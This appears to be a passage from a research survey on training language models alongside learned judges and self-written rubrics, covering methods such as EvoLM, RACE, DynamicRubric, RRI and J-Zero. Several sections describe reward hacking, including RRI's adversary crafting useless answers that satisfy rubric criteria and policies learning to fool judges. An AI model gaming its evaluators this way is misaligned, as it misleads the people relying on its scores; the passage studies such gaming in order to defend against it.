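*URPO* (2025) trains one model as both "player" and "referee" on a mixture of three kinds of data. On reasoning problems with known answers, a rule checks the player's answer. On open-ended prompts, the model scores its own responses. On prompts with several responses already ranked by quality, the referee scores them and earns a reward for matching the ranking. The measure of agreement is Kendall's τ:

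τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Four responses form six pairs, so a referee that gets five right and one wrong scores (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The known answers and the rankings are the outside signals.

ARCO, from Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, judges the separate steps of an agent that searches for information before answering. One of their questions asks when the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor was founded. A reward for the final answer treats a lucky guess of 1755 the same as a careful search. ARCO's rubric model writes three criteria for each step, scores the step on each from −1 to 1 and averages the scores. Training pushes the step scores to add up to the final result, which is 1 if the answer exactly matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The loss for one attempt is:

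(sum of step scores − final result)²

A KL penalty keeps the criteria readable, since the rubric model could otherwise write meaningless text that happened to produce convenient scores. The rubric model and the agent then train on the same attempts. ARCO had the highest exact-match accuracy in all six combinations of dataset and model, by 0.8 to 2.8 points over the next-best method. The leads are small, given 500 test questions per dataset, but their consistency is encouraging.

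The answer key shows only whether the whole attempt worked, so ARCO still has to estimate which steps deserve the credit. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) instead gives its critic the official score and instructs it to base its advice strictly on that score. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) instructs its judge not to guess whether the attempt succeeded, which should make the judge less likely to approve a bad step in an attempt that succeeded by luck.

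An outside signal is harder to find when there is no answer key. CoVerRL (Zong et al.) instead trains a verifier on majority-vote answers, so the verifier can learn to approve a wrong answer that wins the vote.

### EvoLM: alternating between rubrics and responses

EvoLM trains a model to write its own rubrics without preference labels or answer keys. The same Qwen3-8B model writes responses and rubrics, and a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, scores each response against the rubric. This small judge never changes. Training alternates between two phases of 50 steps:

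1. The rubric writer stays fixed while the policy learns from the judge's scores.
2. The policy stays fixed while the rubric writer learns to write criteria that help the judge tell a better response from a worse one.

The reward for a rubric is 0.7 times the gap between the judge's scores for the two responses, plus 0.3 if the rubric is in a valid format. If the judge gives the better response 0.9 and the worse one 0.4, a valid rubric gets a reward of 0.65. Without the format reward, the share of valid rubrics fell from over 85 per cent to 23 per cent.

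Li and colleagues get the pairs mainly by assuming that the policy improves over time, so a current response counts as better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. If the policy instead drifted towards confident nonsense, the rubric writer would learn criteria that favour it.

The rubrics became more specific. Criteria that were only short labels fell from 21.9 to 0.3 per cent of the total, and those containing a specific expected value rose from 6.9 to 19.3 per cent. For one geometry problem, a criterion stating that the maximum area was 144 carried 80 per cent of the weight. A small judge can check for that number without being able to solve the problem.

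The policy averaged 69.3 per cent on the twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7 when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and 67.5 when the untrained Qwen3-8B wrote them. Training the rubric writer first and then freezing it gave 68.3 per cent at best, so alternating added one point. That gain came entirely from two benchmarks, code (up from 80.2 to 86.2 per cent) and chat (up from 35.1 to 42.2). On the other ten, alternating did slightly worse on average.

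Li and colleagues also report that the small judge was more accurate on RewardBench 2 with EvoLM's rubrics than with GPT-4.1's, at 46.0 per cent against 36.6, a relative gain of 25.7 per cent. One version of the frozen rubric writer scored higher still, at 47.2 per cent, but the policy trained with it was worse than EvoLM's. A fixed benchmark was again a poor guide to which evaluator would train the best policy.

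### RACE: switching when the scores stop helping

A fixed schedule can keep training the policy on scores that have gone flat, or revise rubrics that still work. RACE, the method Chen and colleagues propose, uses the same two models as EvoLM but decides what to train from the scores themselves. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and one of three things happens:

- If the scores differ enough, the policy trains on them.
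- If the scores are nearly equal and the responses are also much alike, RACE skips the prompt.
- If the scores are nearly equal but the responses differ, RACE blames the rubric and saves two of the responses for rubric training.

Policy training continues until high, nearly identical scores are common across many prompts. Rubric training then runs until its reward stops improving. Policy phases averaged 27 steps in the first half of training and 21 in the second, which suggests that rubrics stopped distinguishing between responses sooner as the policy improved.

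RACE's policy averaged 73.0 per cent on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM. When the researchers kept sorting prompts but returned to fixed 50-step phases, the average fell back to 71.3, so the timing seems to matter. The eight benchmarks leave out the code and chat tests on which alternating had helped EvoLM most, so the comparison is less favourable to EvoLM. RACE also reduced the share of groups with identical scores, but 24.5 per cent still had them.

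RACE saves these pairs because the old rubric scored the two responses almost equally, but it still uses those scores to decide which response is better, with a fixed rule to break ties. It then rewards new rubrics for widening the gap in the same direction. If the old rubric scored the wrong journey time slightly higher, training would favour rubrics that score it much higher.

### DynamicRubric: old outputs against new ones

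DynamicRubric's rubric writer sees the policy's responses before it writes any criteria, so it can ask about the differences between them. Each criterion is a yes-or-no question with a weight from 1 to 5, and a frozen verifier answers it for every response. The rubric writer's first reward is the weighted average, over all criteria, of:

v(1 − v)

Here v is the share of responses that meet the criterion. The value is 0.25 if two of four responses meet it and zero if all four do.

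This rewards criteria for dividing the responses, even if they don't divide them by quality. "Gives the correct time" and "gives a wrong time" would earn the same reward. Rubrics therefore earn a second reward for reproducing the ranking of anchors, a separate list of responses already ranked by quality.

The researchers then tested whether the evaluator needs fresh outputs. They trained a rubric writer on responses from the original policy and used it to train an improved policy. For the next round, they continued training the rubric writer on either the original policy's responses or the improved policy's. The improved policy's responses gave larger gains, while more training on the original policy's responses could make the rubric writer worse. They also continued training the policy with either the old or the updated rubric writer, and the updated one gave better results on all four writing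 and chat benchmarks. This is the clearest evidence here that staleness itself hurts results, though it covers only one extra round.

In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with DynamicRubric won 67.1 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 38.5. Training with rubrics that a 235-billion-parameter model wrote without seeing the responses gave 58.5 per cent. Tencent has since deployed a model trained with DynamicRubric to answer questions in WeChat's search service, where it handles tens of millions of requests a day. In a live comparison with the previous model, total searches, time spent and positive user behaviour all rose, but the company withheld the figures. These measures come from users rather than the training loop, although people can also spend longer with an answer because it pleases them.

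### RRI: attacking the rubric before using it

EvoLM, RACE and DynamicRubric all revise rubrics in response to what the policy writes. Recursive Reward Improvement (RRI), from Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, looks for a rubric's weaknesses before the policy can exploit them. It trains models for medical work such as referral letters, for which there is no answer key:

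1. A proposer writes a task and a rubric, using passages from medical references.
2. An adversary writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
3. If the honest answer doesn't win by at least 0.20, the system revises the task and rubric, up to twice. It keeps a new criterion only if that criterion favours the honest answer over the useless one.
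4. The policy trains on the result, and the successful attacks help rewrite the proposer's instructions for later tasks.

Nearly 99 per cent of the first-draft rubrics failed the test. This figure overstates the problem, because a rubric fails even when the honest answer wins by 0.19. But the useless answer often scored higher than the honest one, and its average lead in the 9-billion-parameter setting was 0.43 before repair and 0.01 afterwards. The adversary could still beat most of the repaired rubrics, and it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases after the first repair during training.

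One task concerned an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who might need a blood thinner. The original rubric gave high scores to answers that miscalculated the patient's stroke risk and recommended a reduced dose without justification. Once the rubric covered these errors, the average reward for the policy's answers fell from 0.94 to 0.48. Of 12,147 exploits in medicine, law, finance and science, a third involved wrong content that no criterion penalised, and 29 per cent relied on loose wording in the rubric. In another 14 per cent, the rubric's definition of a correct answer was wrong, outdated or too narrow.

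Dai and colleagues tested the policies on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks with rubrics written by doctors. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.424 after ordinary training on self-written tasks. Updating the tasks and rubrics during training raised the score to 0.506, and adding the adversary raised it to 0.533. The adversary accounted for 2.7 of the 10.9 points gained. A 27-billion-parameter model gained 12.4 points.

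A GPT model did the judging in those runs, but the gain was still 10.3 points when a frozen copy of the 9-billion-parameter model filled every supporting role. A self-graded run without access to medical references gained only 4.0 points. Much of the improvement seems to depend on information from outside the model.

*Reward Engine* (2026) also tests a reward against counterexamples before using it. It accepts a repair only if the reward still handles earlier cases correctly, then freezes the reward while it is in use. RRI instead keeps changing how it writes rubrics during training, which lets it respond to new exploits but makes the standard harder to audit.

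### J-Zero: a small gain for the judge, a larger one for the solver

J-Zero, from August 2026, updates the judge's own weights. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, train a challenger to write hard tasks, a solver to answer them and a judge to score the answers. Letting the judge label its own training pairs would reinforce its biases, so the researchers order the pairs by how the responses came about:

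- The solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver trains to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

The researchers checked these rules by asking Claude Opus 4.8 which response in each pair was better. Claude agreed with the first rule 87.9 per cent of the time in the first round and about 66 per cent later, as the tasks got harder for both models. It agreed with the second rule only 21.1 per cent of the time in the first round, but 70 to 80 per cent later. Each rule supplied half the pairs, so Claude agreed with only about 55 per cent of the first round's labels, barely better than chance.

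The judge still improved. RM-Bench is a set of response pairs in which style can help or mislead a judge. In a hard pair, the better response is written more plainly than the worse one. The table sets the judge's results on it beside the solver's, for a solver with 4 billion parameters:

| Measure | Start | Judge kept fixed | Judge updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: all RM-Bench pairs | 92.61% | 92.61% | 93.95% |
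| Judge: hard pairs | 85.08% | 85.08% | 89.85% |
| Judge: easy pairs | 97.40% | 97.40% | 96.66% |
| Solver: benchmarks with checkable answers | 44.9 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Solver: writing and chat benchmarks | 9.6 | 16.4 | 20.8 |

The judge gained 1.34 points, far less than the solver's 9.5 and 11.2, but it had little room to improve. It made about a third fewer mistakes on hard pairs, where polished writing could fool it, and a policy is most likely to exploit that kind of mistake.

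Most of the solver's improvement didn't require a better judge. With the judge fixed, the solver gained 7.8 points on checkable questions and 6.8 on writing and chat. It kept pace with the full method for three rounds and then levelled off, while the full method kept improving through round ten. Updating the judge therefore accounts for about a sixth of the full method's gain on checkable questions and two-fifths of its gain on writing and chat. The rest seems to come from a weak solver catching up with a judge that was already good.

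The benefit also varied with the models used. With a 3-billion-parameter judge instead of an 8-billion one, updating the judge added 0.6 points on checkable questions and 2.8 on writing and chat. When a small Llama model served as challenger and solver, the full method gained only 1.9 and 0.4 points over the starting model. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because language models graded the writing and chat benchmarks and the researchers used benchmark scores to decide when to stop.

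"Zero data" refers only to the loop, because the judge began as a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which had already been trained on a large collection of preferences.

### What stays fixed

Each of these systems leaves something outside the loop:

| System | What training updates | What stays fixed or comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | One model as policy and critic | Programs that check answers; rubrics written by people |
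| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Proof writer and verifier | Proofs scored by experts at the start |
| URPO | One model as player and referee | Known answers; ranked responses |
| ARCO | Agent and rubric model | Answer key; examples from GPT models used before reinforcement learning |
| EvoLM | One model as policy and rubric writer | Small judge; rule that later responses are better |
| RACE | One model as policy and rubric writer | Small judge; rules for sorting prompts and ordering pairs |
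| DynamicRubric | Policy and rubric writer | Verifier; ranked anchor responses |
| RRI | Policy's weights; proposer's instructions | All other models' weights; medical references; description of the target task |
| J-Zero | Challenger, solver and judge | Judge's earlier training; rules for ordering pairs; benchmarks used to decide when to stop |

These outside parts offer very different amounts of protection. An answer key can show that a judge has gone wrong, but a frozen judge that only applies the rubric it receives usually can't. If the EvoLM model wrongly puts the train journey at 2 hours 35 minutes, it may write that figure into both the rubric and its response. The small frozen judge will then accept the error because the response matches the rubric.

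### Can both settle into the same error?

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This is part of their general hypothesis about reward hacking. It fits the self-rewarding loops of Zhu and colleagues, where most of the damage from a weakened judge came from its continued changes, and the leniency that appeared late in RecurSE.

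The 2026 results show that this outcome isn't inevitable. J-Zero's judge improved on a benchmark not used in its training, and policies from several of these systems improved on questions with answer keys. Those scores should not have risen if the judge and policy had merely come to agree with each other. But these tests can't rule out a shared error about what makes a good letter or sound advice, and a learned judge matters most for tasks like these.

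Using separate models may help. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) concludes that critiques are more reliable for training when they come from different models or when something outside the model validates them. Outside validation is the stronger safeguard, because Zhou found that a policy could learn to fool judges from three model families at once.

URPO reportedly also found that purely self-generated reward fails to get a reliable evaluator started. This fits URPO's design, which trains the evaluator on ranked responses, and the failures of self-rewarding in small models. DynamicRubric's experiment without anchor rankings shows that a model can improve judgement it already has, but leaves open whether it could acquire that judgement from its own rewards. The rubric writer started from Qwen3-8B, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions.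 Without the anchor rankings, it averaged 56.9 per cent on six tests of judging, compared with 58.1 with them and about 38 before training. But the untrained model scored well below 50 per cent on some two-way comparisons, probably because ties counted as errors, and a reward for separating responses would raise those scores just by breaking ties.
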